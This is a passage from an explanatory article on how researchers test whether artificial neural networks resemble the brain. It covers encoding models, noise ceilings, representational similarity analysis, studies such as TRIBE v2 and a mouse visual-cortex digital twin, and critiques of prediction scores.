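where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and *I* is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For a single unit, this is simple enough to do by hand. Say the unit's activity for three photographs is 1, 2 and 3, and the voxel's responses are 2, 4 and 6. Then *X*ᵀ*X* is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and *X*ᵀ*Y* is 2 + 8 + 18 = 28. Without a penalty, the weight is 28/14 = 2, which fits perfectly. With λ = 2, it is 28/16 = 1.75. The fit to these three photographs gets slightly worse, but when the recordings are noisy, smaller weights usually predict new responses better. Researchers pick λ by trying several values on part of the fitting data.

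Finally, they multiply the network's activity for the 200 unseen photographs by *W* to predict each voxel's responses, then correlate these predictions with the recorded responses. This correlation is the voxel's prediction score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the recordings, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The network does the hard part of this procedure, which is turning the stimulus into features that a weighted sum can use. A face can appear anywhere in a photograph and at any size, so no weighted sum of pixels would reveal whether there is one, but a weighted sum of units in a late layer might. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* calls this step the linearizing transform, and says that choosing it is the most important decision an experimenter makes with an encoding model. For language, it favours the internal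 activity of language models, which predicts brain activity much better than older word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words).

Fitting the weights also makes the test lenient, because a high score means only that some weighted combination of units tracks the voxel's activity. The rest of the layer may resemble nothing in the brain, so some researchers also try to predict the units from the neurons.

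### The noise ceiling

If someone sees the same photograph twice, a given voxel will respond a little differently each time, because the person's attention drifts, the heart beats, and the scanner adds noise. No model can predict these differences from the photograph, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could get, given how reliable the recordings are.

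Researchers measure reliability by showing the same stimuli twice and correlating the two sets of responses. Suppose the correlation is 0.49. If each recording is a repeatable response plus random noise, then 49% of the variance in the recordings is repeatable. A perfect model would predict the repeatable part exactly, and its correlation with one recording would be the square root of that share, √0.49 = 0.70. This ceiling is higher than the reliability because both recordings contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction contains none. A model with a raw correlation of 0.35 would have a normalised score of 0.35/0.70 = 0.50.

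The share of variance that a model explains is the square of the correlation, so this score does not mean that the model explains half of the response. The model explains 0.50² = 25% of the variance that any model could explain, and 0.35² ≈ 12% of all the variance in the recordings. Different research teams could therefore accurately report 0.35, 50% or 25% for the same model and data.

The ceiling is also an estimate. If the true reliability in the example were 0.64, the ceiling would be 0.80 and the normalised score would fall to 0.44. Some of what the calculation treats as noise is also real brain activity. A person who sees the same photograph of a dog twice might think of a childhood pet the first time and of lunch the second. A model that reaches the ceiling has therefore captured only the part of the response that the stimulus reliably produces, which is much less than all of the brain's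 activity at the time.

### Comparing patterns without fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with the brain without fitting weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers measure how far apart the two patterns of activity are in the brain, and do the same in the network. Each set of distances forms a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researchers then check whether the pairs that are far apart in one matrix are also far apart in the other.

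In the earlier example of the spaniel, the terrier and the teapot, two voxels might respond with the patterns (5, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 5) respectively. The straight-line distance between the two dogs' patterns is 1, while the teapot's pattern is 5 from the terrier's and about 5.7 from the spaniel's. Network A has three units, which respond to the same three objects with (0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 3). Network B sorts mainly by colour, and the terrier and the teapot are both white.

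| Pair | Brain area | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel and terrier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Terrier and teapot | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Spaniel and teapot | 5.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

Network A has a different number of units from the brain area and different distances, but its distances rank the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Network B swaps the order of the first two pairs, so its rank correlation is 0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 64 objects give 2,016 pairs.

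Similarity analysis and the encoding model can score the same network differently. If 50 of a layer's 4,000 units carried everything that a brain area encodes, an encoding model could give those 50 large weights and score well. Similarity analysis counts all 4,000 units, so the score may be low if the other 3,950 respond to unrelated things. It is therefore the more direct test of whether the layer and the brain area share a representation.

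### From monkey vision to human language

In the early 2010s, neuroscientists had reasonably accurate models of the first stage of the visual cortex but much less success with the later stages. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, made progress by training networks to recognise objects and only then comparing them with neurons. They used electrode recordings from two macaques, with 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end of the ventral stream, and 128 in V4, which provides most of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, at varying positions, sizes and angles, against unrelated backgrounds.

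The researchers tested thousands of small networks and found that the networks that sorted the objects better were also better at predicting the responses of the inferior temporal neurons. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks whose designs a search had optimised for accuracy. The best networks optimised for accuracy predicted the neurons as well as the best networks from a search optimised for predicting the neurons.

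They then built a larger network with four layers, optimised on different objects and backgrounds, and used the recordings only to fit the final weights. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median inferior temporal site (a normalised correlation of about 0.70), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it matched V4 best, explaining 51.7%. The stages of the network roughly followed the stages of the brain, although nobody had trained it to do this. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, a study by other researchers, reports the same order in a comparison of a convolutional network with macaque recordings. Early layers predicted V4 better, while later layers predicted the inferior temporal cortex better.

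These neurons carry information about object categories, but that alone does not explain why the network predicted them so well. Yamins and colleagues compared the network with a hypothetical model that had perfect access to the category labels. That model predicted the inferior temporal neurons worse than the network did and explained almost none of the variance in V4. So the network had captured something about how the brain processes an image on the way to recognising it. However, all the networks in the searches were convolutional, a design that engineers had borrowed from the visual cortex. The researchers concluded that neither training for accuracy nor the layered design was enough without the other, which is a weaker claim than that the task by itself forces a brain-like solution.

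*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) combined several tests of how well a network predicts neurons and behaviour into a single score, and ranked networks on a website where anyone could submit one. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to score higher, but the relationship weakened at about 70% accuracy. Some small networks scored higher than many of the most accurate ones, and no network predicted all of the variation in the neurons and behaviour. The weakening is a problem for the convergence argument, because it implies that, past a certain point, getting better at the task does little to make a network more like the brain. A defender could say that sorting photographs is too narrow a task, because the brain's visual system has many other jobs.

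For language, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. Two were fMRI scans, one of people reading short passages and the other of people listening to stories. The third came from electrodes that recorded brain activity while people read sentences. The best models were transformers, with normalised scores close to 100% on the passages and the sentences. The top model overall, GPT-2 XL, reached only 32% on the stories.

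The noise ceilings were 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A score of 100% on the passages therefore means a raw correlation of about 0.32, which is roughly 10% of the variance in the recordings. For the sentences, it means about 3%. The models may well have captured nearly all the predictable variance in these recordings, but that was a very small share of the total.

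Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.44 across models, while performance on other language tasks didn't show this relationship. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction. But networks with random weights, which had not learned any language, also scored well above chance once the researchers fitted the final weights to the recordings. They concluded that a network's architecture contributes a lot to its score. This result also complicates their interpretation of the correlation, because it implies that part of a trained network's score can't come from what it has learned about language.

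### A model of the whole human cortex

All these researchers tested how brain-like existing networks were. Others now train networks on brain recordings to build good predictors of brain activity. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex and in 8,802 voxels deeper in the brain. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes it as a digital twin of human neural activity.

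d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, explain how it works. Three existing AI models process the stimulus, and the researchers leave their weights unchanged. Llama 3.2, a language model, processes each word together with the 1,024 words before it. Wav2Vec-BERT processes the sound and V-JEPA 2 the video, in clips covering the previous four seconds. Every half second, the program condenses the internal activity of all three into a list of 1,152 numbers. A new transformer, which the researchers trained on brain recordings, takes in 100 seconds of these lists at a time, and a final layer converts its output into a predicted response for each part of the brain.

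The final layer has a separate set of weights for each person in the training data, plus one for an unknown person. In about a tenth of training cases, the program used the unknown person's weights, so they came to represent something like an average brain. It also blanked out each of the three inputs 30% of the time, always leaving at least one, which prepared the model for silent films and podcasts.

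The result is an encoding model that uses a transformer instead of a weighted sum. d'Ascoli and colleagues think this is an improvement because the relationship between an AI model's representations and the brain's isn't truly linear. They tested this by building a linear version with the same inputs, and TRIBE v2 did better on every dataset. But if the more flexible fitted transformer accounts for more of the accuracy, a good score is weaker evidence that Llama or V-JEPA 2 is like the brain.

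The paper's abstract mentions over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but most of this was for testing. The researchers trained the model on 451.6 hours from 25 people. Four of those people supplied almost 60% of the training data, mainly by watching six seasons of *Friends*. The other 695 people provided 666.1 hours, in four datasets not used in training.

The best result came from the Human Connectome Project, a dataset of 176 people who watched films in an unusually powerful scanner. TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for the median person's own recording. The model did better because one person's scan also contains noise, stray thoughts and peculiarities, most of which disappear in an average.

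If, for example, 4% of the variance in each person's recording came from a response everyone shares, each person would have a correlation of about 0.2 with the group average. The average of 176 recordings would have a reliability of about 0.88, which would limit a model's correlation with it to about 0.94. A model scoring 0.4 would be less than halfway to that ceiling. The example isn't an estimate of the real ceiling, which differs between brain regions, but it shows that a model could correlate with the group average twice as strongly as the typical person does and still miss most of what the group's brains have in common.

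Predicting a particular person's brain activity is harder. In 2025, an earlier version of TRIBE won the Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted four individuals' responses to films. Its mean correlation was 0.21, and the runner-up's was the same to two decimal places. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 could adapt to a new person. After one pass of training on up to an hour of that person's recordings, it scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained only on that person. This result is more relevant to predicting how one individual will respond, but it requires scanning that individual first.

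More data may help. As the researchers increased the hours of training data per person, the score kept rising with no sign of levelling off. But it rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of scanner time raised the score by roughly the same amount. Going from 40 hours to 80 would add about as much as going from 10 to 20, but would take four times as much extra scanning.

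The most striking tests were simulated experiments. Neuroscientists often flash pictures at a volunteer to find the brain areas that respond to a certain category, and d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated this by showing the model one image every eight seconds. This input was unlike the training data, which consisted of films, clips and stories. The model's predicted response peaked five seconds after each picture, as it should, and was strongest in the known areas for faces, places, bodies and written words. In the language experiments, it predicted more activity for speech than for other sounds in the correct areas, and activity that leaned more to the left hemisphere for sentences than for lists of words. The predicted maps correlated significantly with averaged maps from real volunteers. Neuroscientists already knew all of these results, so the tests show that the model can recover established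 facts, but they don't yet show whether it can be trusted on open questions.

In the single-author preprint *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tried some classic experiments that Meta's team had left out. In a real brain, the early visual areas map the visual field, with the left half of the view on the right side of the brain. The primary auditory cortex maps sound frequency, and an area called MT+ responds strongly to movement.

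Strawa first checked that the analysis could find such maps by running it on two artificial models, one with maps built in and one without, and it gave the right answer for both. TRIBE v2 easily passed the motion test. Of the 1% of points on the cortex that preferred moving dots most strongly, 22% were in MT+, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. The figure fell to about 11%, still far above chance, when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos. But TRIBE v2 had no left-right map, and the frequencies that different parts of its auditory cortex preferred spanned only 0.14 octaves, compared with 2 octaves in the artificial model with a map.

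The visual map is missing because TRIBE v2 saves memory by averaging V-JEPA 2's activity over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. d'Ascoli and colleagues had warned that this would probably hurt predictions in early visual areas. The missing sound map is harder to explain, because the audio part of the model does no such averaging. Strawa suggests that the cause may be training mostly on speech and film sound. Anyone who used TRIBE v2 in place of a human volunteer would get sensible answers about faces but wrong answers about where on the screen they appeared.

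d'Ascoli and colleagues also point out that the model has no sense of touch, smell or balance. They consider it more fundamental that it treats the brain as a passive observer, and doesn't model people deciding or doing anything.

### A digital twin of a mouse's visual cortex

Researchers can record thousands of individual neurons at once in mice by giving the neurons a protein that glows when they are active and watching them through a microscope. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* to record about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the mice watched natural videos. Each mouse had its head fixed in place but could run on a treadmill.

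The model has four parts. The first uses the mouse's eye position to work out what the mouse could see of the screen. The second takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is. The third and largest part, the core, turns the video into a set of visual features. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of these features at one location in the image. This is close to an ordinary encoding model, except that the features come from training on neural activity instead of on a task.

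Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. If most of what the core learned was common to all mice, the new animals should need little data, and this is what happened. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of recordings was enough for a median normalised correlation of 0.65 in every new mouse. A model trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. (A normalised correlation of 0.65 means about 42% of the explainable variance.)

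Wang and colleagues trained the model only on natural videos, then gave it the tougher test of predicting responses to other kinds of images: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of moving dots. The models with the shared core did better than the single-mouse models on all of them. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to natural video were enough for a correlation above 0.55.

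The predictions also reproduced the properties of individual neurons. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to edges at a certain angle, and the researchers measured this angle in about 30,000 real neurons and their simulated counterparts. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference between the real and simulated angles was 4 degrees. In a wider group of 43% of the neurons, it was 7 degrees.

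Wang and colleagues then compared their model with anatomy, using data from the MICrONS project. The project recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, and later sliced the tissue and reconstructed its cells and connections with an electron microscope. The researchers fitted the model to the activity data alone. For each neuron, the model has 512 readout weights, which describe the features the neuron responds to. From these weights, a simple classifier could identify which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 cell types defined by shape, accuracy was 32%, compared with 9% for guessing.

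The cell types lie at different depths, and the microscope's signal gets noisier with depth, so the classifier might have learned to recognise noise. To rule this out, the researchers built a classifier that used only each neuron's depth, and found that adding the 512 weights improved it significantly. Other MICrONS researchers found that the same weights helped predict which neurons connect to each other, even after accounting for how close the cells' branches were. So a model fitted only to neurons' activity carried some information about their structure and wiring, which is better evidence about mechanism than a prediction score. The accuracies are modest, though. The classifier can get a cell type wrong two times out of three, so the weights are only statistically related to the anatomy.

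Unlike TRIBE v2, the mouse model has a map of the visual field, because each neuron's readout has its own location. The MICrONS paper *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the model tends to place a neuron's preferred location closer to the centre of the screen than traditional measurements do. This could be a bias from the model's design, or the model could be right and the traditional method wrong. When the researchers applied the traditional method to the simulated neurons, the results closely matched those from the real neurons.

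Wang and colleagues describe their work as progress towards a digital twin of the mouse visual system, but say it covers only parts of that system, in a mouse passively watching a screen. Information about the mouse's behaviour made little difference in that setting: removing the eye-position part of the model reduced its accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the part for running and pupil size reduced it by 2.8%. Behaviour might matter much more in a mouse that is hunting or escaping.

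### Designing images that drive neurons

A model can accurately predict a neuron's responses to held-out photographs while relying on different features than the neuron does. This can happen because features often occur together in natural photographs, as faces do with hair and animals do with grass. If a neuron responds to eyes and the model's predictions depend on hair, the predictions will match the neuron's responses to nearly every photograph. One way to detect the difference is to use the model to generate an image that it predicts will have an extreme effect on the neuron, then show the image to the animal and measure the neuron's response.

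Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used deep networks to design images that would control neural activity in area V4 of monkeys. The networks had first learned to recognise objects from more than a million labelled images, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. In the general method, researchers fit an encoding model to a recording site and then fix its weights. They start with an image, calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the predicted response, change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Training a network uses the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the image.

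The images pushed V4 sites beyond the levels of activity that occur naturally. If the network had picked up on the wrong features, the images would have excited the simulated sites but done little to the real ones. Bashivan and colleagues also controlled sites independently of one another, even when those sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. That is harder than exciting a single site, because an image with more contrast or detail would tend to excite all of them. They say the method is not yet perfect, and expect more accurate networks to give more accurate control.

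This result is much better evidence than a correlation on held-out photographs, because the images were unlike any used to fit the model and the prediction could easily have failed. It is still evidence about activity, not about mechanism. Bashivan and colleagues also didn't need to understand how the network worked to use it. One of the researchers told Neuroscience News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

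Studies of mice now rely heavily on this kind of simulation. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million images for each simulated neuron, far more than an animal could be shown. The paper describes its reliance on digital twins as its most important limitation, and defends it by citing earlier studies in living animals, which confirmed that the images a twin predicts will excite a neuron do so. The study also used only neurons whose responses the model predicted accurately, and checked its results with a second model. Both precautions are sensible, but the second is weaker, since two models trained on the same recordings could easily share a mistake.

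## What a good prediction of brain activity does and does not show

A high prediction score does not by itself show that a network and a brain share a representation or a mechanism, or that the network explains how the brain does its work. Neuroscientists often take a high score as a sign of a shared representation, but a network might predict a voxel well only because both respond to how fast someone is talking.

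### Scores for the wrong reasons

A story can correlate with a recording of a listener's brain activity for many reasons that have little to do with meaning. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, lists several, including the timing of the words, how common each word is, and autocorrelation, the tendency of a signal to resemble itself from one moment to the next. Any of these confounds can raise an encoding model's score.

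A language model can predict some brain activity simply because people hear more words during some scans than others. A listener might hear eight words during one two-second scan and three during the next, and a voxel that responds a little to every word will be more active for the first. If researchers add up the model's activity over the words in each scan, the total will usually be larger for the first scan too, whatever the activity encodes. They could replace the model with random positive numbers for each word and still predict some of the voxel's activity.

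Word position can cause a similar problem. Suppose people read four-sentence passages, and activity in some brain area rises from the first sentence to the last as they piece the scene together. GPT-2 receives each word and its position, so a weighted sum of its units can rise too, from position alone. Testing on new passages won't reveal the problem, because they also have a first and a last sentence.

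The blood signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together are similar, which is called autocorrelation. If a voxel reads 0.8 at 10 seconds and 0.6 at 14 seconds, then 0.7 is a good guess for 12 seconds, even without any knowledge of the story. If a researcher holds out single scans at random, a model can predict them this way, because nearly every held-out scan has neighbours in the data used for fitting. Holding out whole stories prevents this.

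Slow signals are also more likely to correlate by chance. With 300 independent scans, the correlation between two unrelated signals will typically be within about 0.06 of zero. If the signals drift so slowly that the 300 scans are equivalent to only about 25 independent ones, a typical chance correlation is about 0.2. That is roughly the noise ceiling of two of the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used to compare language models. Averaging over many voxels cancels some of this, but less than it would if neighbouring voxels didn't tend to drift together.

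The number of units in a network also affects how well it predicts brain activity. Imagine images of 100 pixels and a voxel that responds to overall brightness. One unit that adds up the pixels with random weights would predict the voxel poorly. But 100 such units, each with its own random weights, together preserve the value of every pixel, so some weighted sum of them gives the brightness exactly. With enough data, the fitting will find that sum, even though the units were never trained to detect brightness. This may partly explain why networks with random weights scored above chance in Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison, and it favours wide networks over narrow ones.

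*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that were trained only on written text but could predict activity in the parts of auditory cortex that process speech sounds. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the models' information about letters stood in for information about sounds. When Toneva and her colleagues located and disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict this activity. An experimenter could also look for words whose letter counts are a poor guide to their sound counts, such as "though", which has six letters and two sounds, or "taxi", which has four letters and five sounds.

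Toneva says that the team caught this only because neuroscientists already understand auditory cortex fairly well. Few people would be surprised if a language model predicted activity in a poorly understood part of the frontal lobe, so researchers could easily mistake a similar coincidence there for a discovery.

Researchers can control for known confounds by fitting a separate encoding model that uses only those confounds. Suppose word rate, position and word length together explain 6% of a voxel's variance, the language model's activity explains 9%, and the two combined explain 10%. Then 4 percentage points are unique to the language model, 1 is unique to the confounds, and the other 5 could come from either. The language model's contribution is therefore between 4 and 9 points, depending on how many of the shared points are credited to it.

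The strict answer isn't necessarily right. In ordinary language, rare words tend to be long and later sentences have more context to draw on, so some of those 5 points may come from the processing that researchers want to study. Strictness protects against false discoveries but misses some real ones, and the L-PACT reanalysis shows how large that loss can be.

### The L-PACT reanalysis

L-PACT is a test that Jia, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, described in a preprint in May 2026. Jia applied it to three sets of recordings of people following natural language. Two of them, Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG, came from electrodes in or on the brain. The third, MEG-MASC, came from magnetoencephalography, which picks up the weak magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head. Each comparison between a language model and the recordings had to pass four gates:

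1. Prediction. The model's activity must predict held-out recordings better than a baseline of simple features does, and better than the best of eight controls. The controls include random features with the same count or the same autocorrelation, the model's activity shifted in time, and its activity when the words are out of order.
2. Relations. The model's scores across the recording sites must form a profile like the one that a site in the brain has with those same sites, and the likeness must be closer than any control achieves.
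3. Removal. Deleting one kind of information from the model's activity, such as how surprising each word is, must hurt the prediction of the matching brain responses more than it hurts the others.
4. Reliability. The model's score must come close to the level at which brain recordings agree with one another.

A comparison also had to hold up across people and recording sessions. Jia assigns 1 to each pass and 0 to each failure and multiplies these values, so a single failure makes the product 0, however high the prediction score.

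None of the 146 comparisons in the final table passed any of the four gates. Many results would have passed under looser rules. In the larger tables behind the final one, language models beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, and their profiles had some similarity to the brain's in 1,224 of 2,304, but in all of these some control did at least as well. Removing information reduced the score in 2,710 of 4,320 cases, but Jia did not count these reductions because no comparison had passed the prediction gate.

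A test that rejects everything is of little use, so Jia checked whether L-PACT could accept anything. The recordings were internally consistent, and the analysis could detect word onsets and the rise and fall of the sound. A simulated signal added to artificial data passed all four gates. The most persuasive check used one brain recording in place of the language model. In Brain Treebank, the profile from one session resembled the profile from another much more than it resembled shuffled versions. The same check failed in Podcast ECoG, where the comparison was between different people. The advantage over shuffling there was 0.023, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

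If one person's brain can't reliably pass for another's on a set of recordings, we learn little from a language model's failure on the same recordings. Jia also put the brain recordings through only the second and fourth gates, so only the simulated signal is known to pass all four, and a second human brain might not.

The preprint's title says that prediction scores are not enough, but the language models in its analysis mostly scored poorly. Jia reports a positive raw correlation in only 35 of the 414 prediction comparisons. The well-known results for language models are scores near the noise ceiling, and L-PACT can't show that confounds produced those scores if its analysis didn't reproduce them.

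The study has other limits, most of which Jia acknowledges. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 came from MEG-MASC, which had only one session suitable for the second gate. Jia used processed recordings and stored model activity, not the raw files. The six language models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion weights. One control swaps the labels of a model's layers, so it still supplies real language-model activity, and losing to it shows only that one layer predicts no better than another. Jia grants that strict controls can absorb real language processing and that the all-or-nothing rule can turn partial evidence into a negative verdict. Jia also says the result does not mean that language models and brains are unrelated.

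L-PACT is therefore more useful as a list of what a strong claim requires than as evidence that language models fail to resemble brains.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Even a prediction score that holds up under every control doesn't show how much of the network resembles the brain, because an encoding model can give little or no weight to units that don't improve its predictions.

Suppose a brain area encodes two independent features of an image, its brightness and the size of the object in it. A network has ten units. Two carry those features and the other eight each carry a different one, with all ten features independent of one another. The network predicts the brain area perfectly, because the encoding model can give the eight extra units a weight of zero. When the brain area's activity is used to predict the network's units instead, it predicts two of them perfectly and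 the other eight not at all, so on average it explains (2 × 100% + 8 × 0%) / 10 = 20% of their variance. Mixing the features doesn't change this average. If every unit were an equal blend of all ten features, the brain area's activity would explain 20% of the variance of each.

The usual score is 100% for this network, but it would also be 100% for a network with only the two shared features or for one with those two and 98 others. The reverse prediction score is 20% for this network, but it would be 100% for the network with only the shared features and 2% for the one with 98 others.

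Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar ran this test on real recordings and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears and cars, and another 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. The networks predicted the activity of neurons in the primate brain fairly well, but the neurons' activity predicted many of the networks' internal features less well.

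Some of this asymmetry may arise because electrodes sample very few neurons. If an area encodes a thousand features and the electrodes catch neurons for only fifty of them, the recorded neurons will fail to predict many of the network's units even if the network is a perfect copy. But sparse sampling would also make it hard to predict one animal's neurons from another's, and Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they compared brains with each other. This makes sparse sampling a much weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out, because neurons recorded from the same area of two brains may be alike in ways that make them easy to predict from each other, such as a shared preference for certain shapes. The announcement also doesn't give the size of the gap, so it is hard to judge how much of a typical network has no counterpart in the brain.

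Muzellec and Kar also found that the parts of the networks that matched the brain were better at predicting human behaviour. This can support either side. Those who favour the networks as models can say that they contain a brain-like part, which researchers can now find and study separately. Kar is more critical, saying that models which fail the reverse test don't really serve as good hypotheses about the brain. The features that don't match the brain are a worry for anyone who wants to predict the network, because they help determine what it does and knowledge of how people see gives no guidance on them.

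### Picking out the right model

If one of the networks that researchers compare worked the way the brain does, the usual comparison should rank it first. Researchers can't check this with real brain data, because nobody knows which network is right, but they can check it by simulation. They choose one network, treat its output as if it were brain data, and see whether the comparison ranks that network first.

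*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) describes an early test of this kind by Han, Poggio and Cheung, which used the activity of artificial networks in place of brain recordings. When the candidates included the design that had produced the data, linear regression identified it in most but not all cases, and centred kernel alignment, which compares representations without fitting weights, ranked it first. When that design was left out, centred kernel alignment did not clearly show whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer. Regression was slightly less likely to choose the wrong family. The conditions were easy because the simulated recordings contained no noise.

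Avitan and Golan made the conditions more realistic, with human choices instead of brain recordings. They started from a dataset in which people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. They took 20 networks that process images and, for each one, fitted a table of weights to 4.5 million of these choices. The weights reshape the network's activity so that its similarities between objects agree better with people's. A formula then turns the similarities into choices. If *S*(a, b) is the similarity between two photographs, the chance of choosing c as the odd one out is

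*e*^(*S*(a, b)/*T*) / [*e*^(*S*(a, b)/*T*) + *e*^(*S*(a, c)/*T*) + *e*^(*S*(b, c)/*T*)]

Suppose the spaniel and the terrier have a similarity of 2, and the teapot has a similarity of 0 to each. The model chooses the teapot 79% of the time with *T* = 1 but only 58% of the time with *T* = 2, so a higher *T* makes the choices more variable. Avitan and Golan set *T* so that the simulated choices were as variable as those of real people, who agree with the majority on about 68% of trials.

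They then had each network generate artificial choices, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which one predicted new choices best. They repeated this 30 times for each network and each amount of data. The network that had generated the choices should have predicted best every time. More data helped, but even with millions of choices it did so less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, with some networks tending to predict best on choices that others had generated.

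The comparisons picked the wrong network mainly because of the fitted weights. The weights change which objects a network treats as similar, so a network that starts out quite different from the true one can end up close to it. Networks were also harder to tell apart correctly when their reshaped activity varied in more independent ways. Stricter comparisons, with fewer weights or none, identified the right network more reliably but predicted human choices less accurately.

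Eighty per cent is still much better than the 5% that guessing would give, so the comparisons have some value. But the simulation is easier than real research because the true model is always among the candidates. In practice, probably none of the candidates is the brain's actual method, and the winner is only the best of the networks tested.

Ties also occur with real recordings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. It counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best network's margin of uncertainty. In most visual areas, several networks tied. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest scores overall. Networks that learn to match pictures with captions and one that learns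 to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes scored almost as high. These results support several theories of how the visual cortex learns nearly equally well, so V-JEPA 2's score alone doesn't show that the visual cortex learns by predicting missing parts of what it sees.

### A Turing test for models of the brain

A model's score is easier to interpret if we know what score another brain would get. Höfling and colleagues adopt the NeuroAI Turing test, which Feather and others proposed in 2025 and named after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. A model passes if its representations resemble those of a brain as closely as another brain's do. This is a more sensible target than a perfect score, because people's brains differ, and even one person's visual cortex predicts another's imperfectly.

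How hard the test is depends on the measure. When Höfling and colleagues used regression, the best networks matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain level in almost every visual area, so the test could no longer separate them. The networks showed no comparable sign of reaching that level under representational similarity analysis.

A network can predict a person's brain activity better than another person's can, partly because recordings are noisy. With the reliability of 0.49 from the earlier example, a perfect network would reach the ceiling of 0.70. A second person with identical repeatable responses would reach only 0.49, because that person's recording is noisy too. A network whose predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the repeatable response would also reach 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), even though it missed about half of the variance in that response. Averaging repeated recordings, as Höfling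 and colleagues did, reduces the network's advantage, but some noise always remains.

Each visual area in one person's brain predicts some areas of another person's brain well and others badly. A further proposed requirement is that, for a network layer to really resemble an area, it should show the same pattern. In the invented figures below, the layer predicts V1, the first visual area of the cortex, as well as the brain area does.

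| Area to predict | Score from another person's V1 | Score from the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| V4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Face area | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The layer and the real V1 predict V1 equally well. But the real V1's predictions get steadily worse for areas further along the visual stream, while the layer predicts the face area as well as it predicts V1. The correlation between their prediction accuracies across areas is about −0.27, so the layer is a poor match for V1's representation. It probably contains a mixture of simple and complex features, from which an encoding model can pick those that best predict each area.

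Höfling and colleagues found that these profiles were very stable from person to person, while even networks with top scores often failed to reproduce them. They recommend asking for stronger evidence, such as a matching profile, before claiming that a network computes as the visual cortex does, though a network with a high score can still be a good tool for predicting brain activity. This requirement may be a little unfair to networks that divide up the work of vision differently, since a good model might do in one layer what the brain does in two areas. But that would still be a difference in organisation, and any claim that the two are alike would have to allow for it.

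*Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), a conference abstract, reports a similar result from a direct comparison of face and scene detectors. The study tested 35 networks with the procedure neuroscientists use to find face, place, body and word areas in people. All the trained networks had units that preferred these categories, and the untrained ones did not. The researchers then compared the units' responses to 515 images with responses in nine brain areas of eight people. Between people, the typical correlation was 0.71 for an area's overall response and 0.47 for its detailed pattern. Between the networks' units and people, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.21, and no network reached the level of agreement between people in any area.

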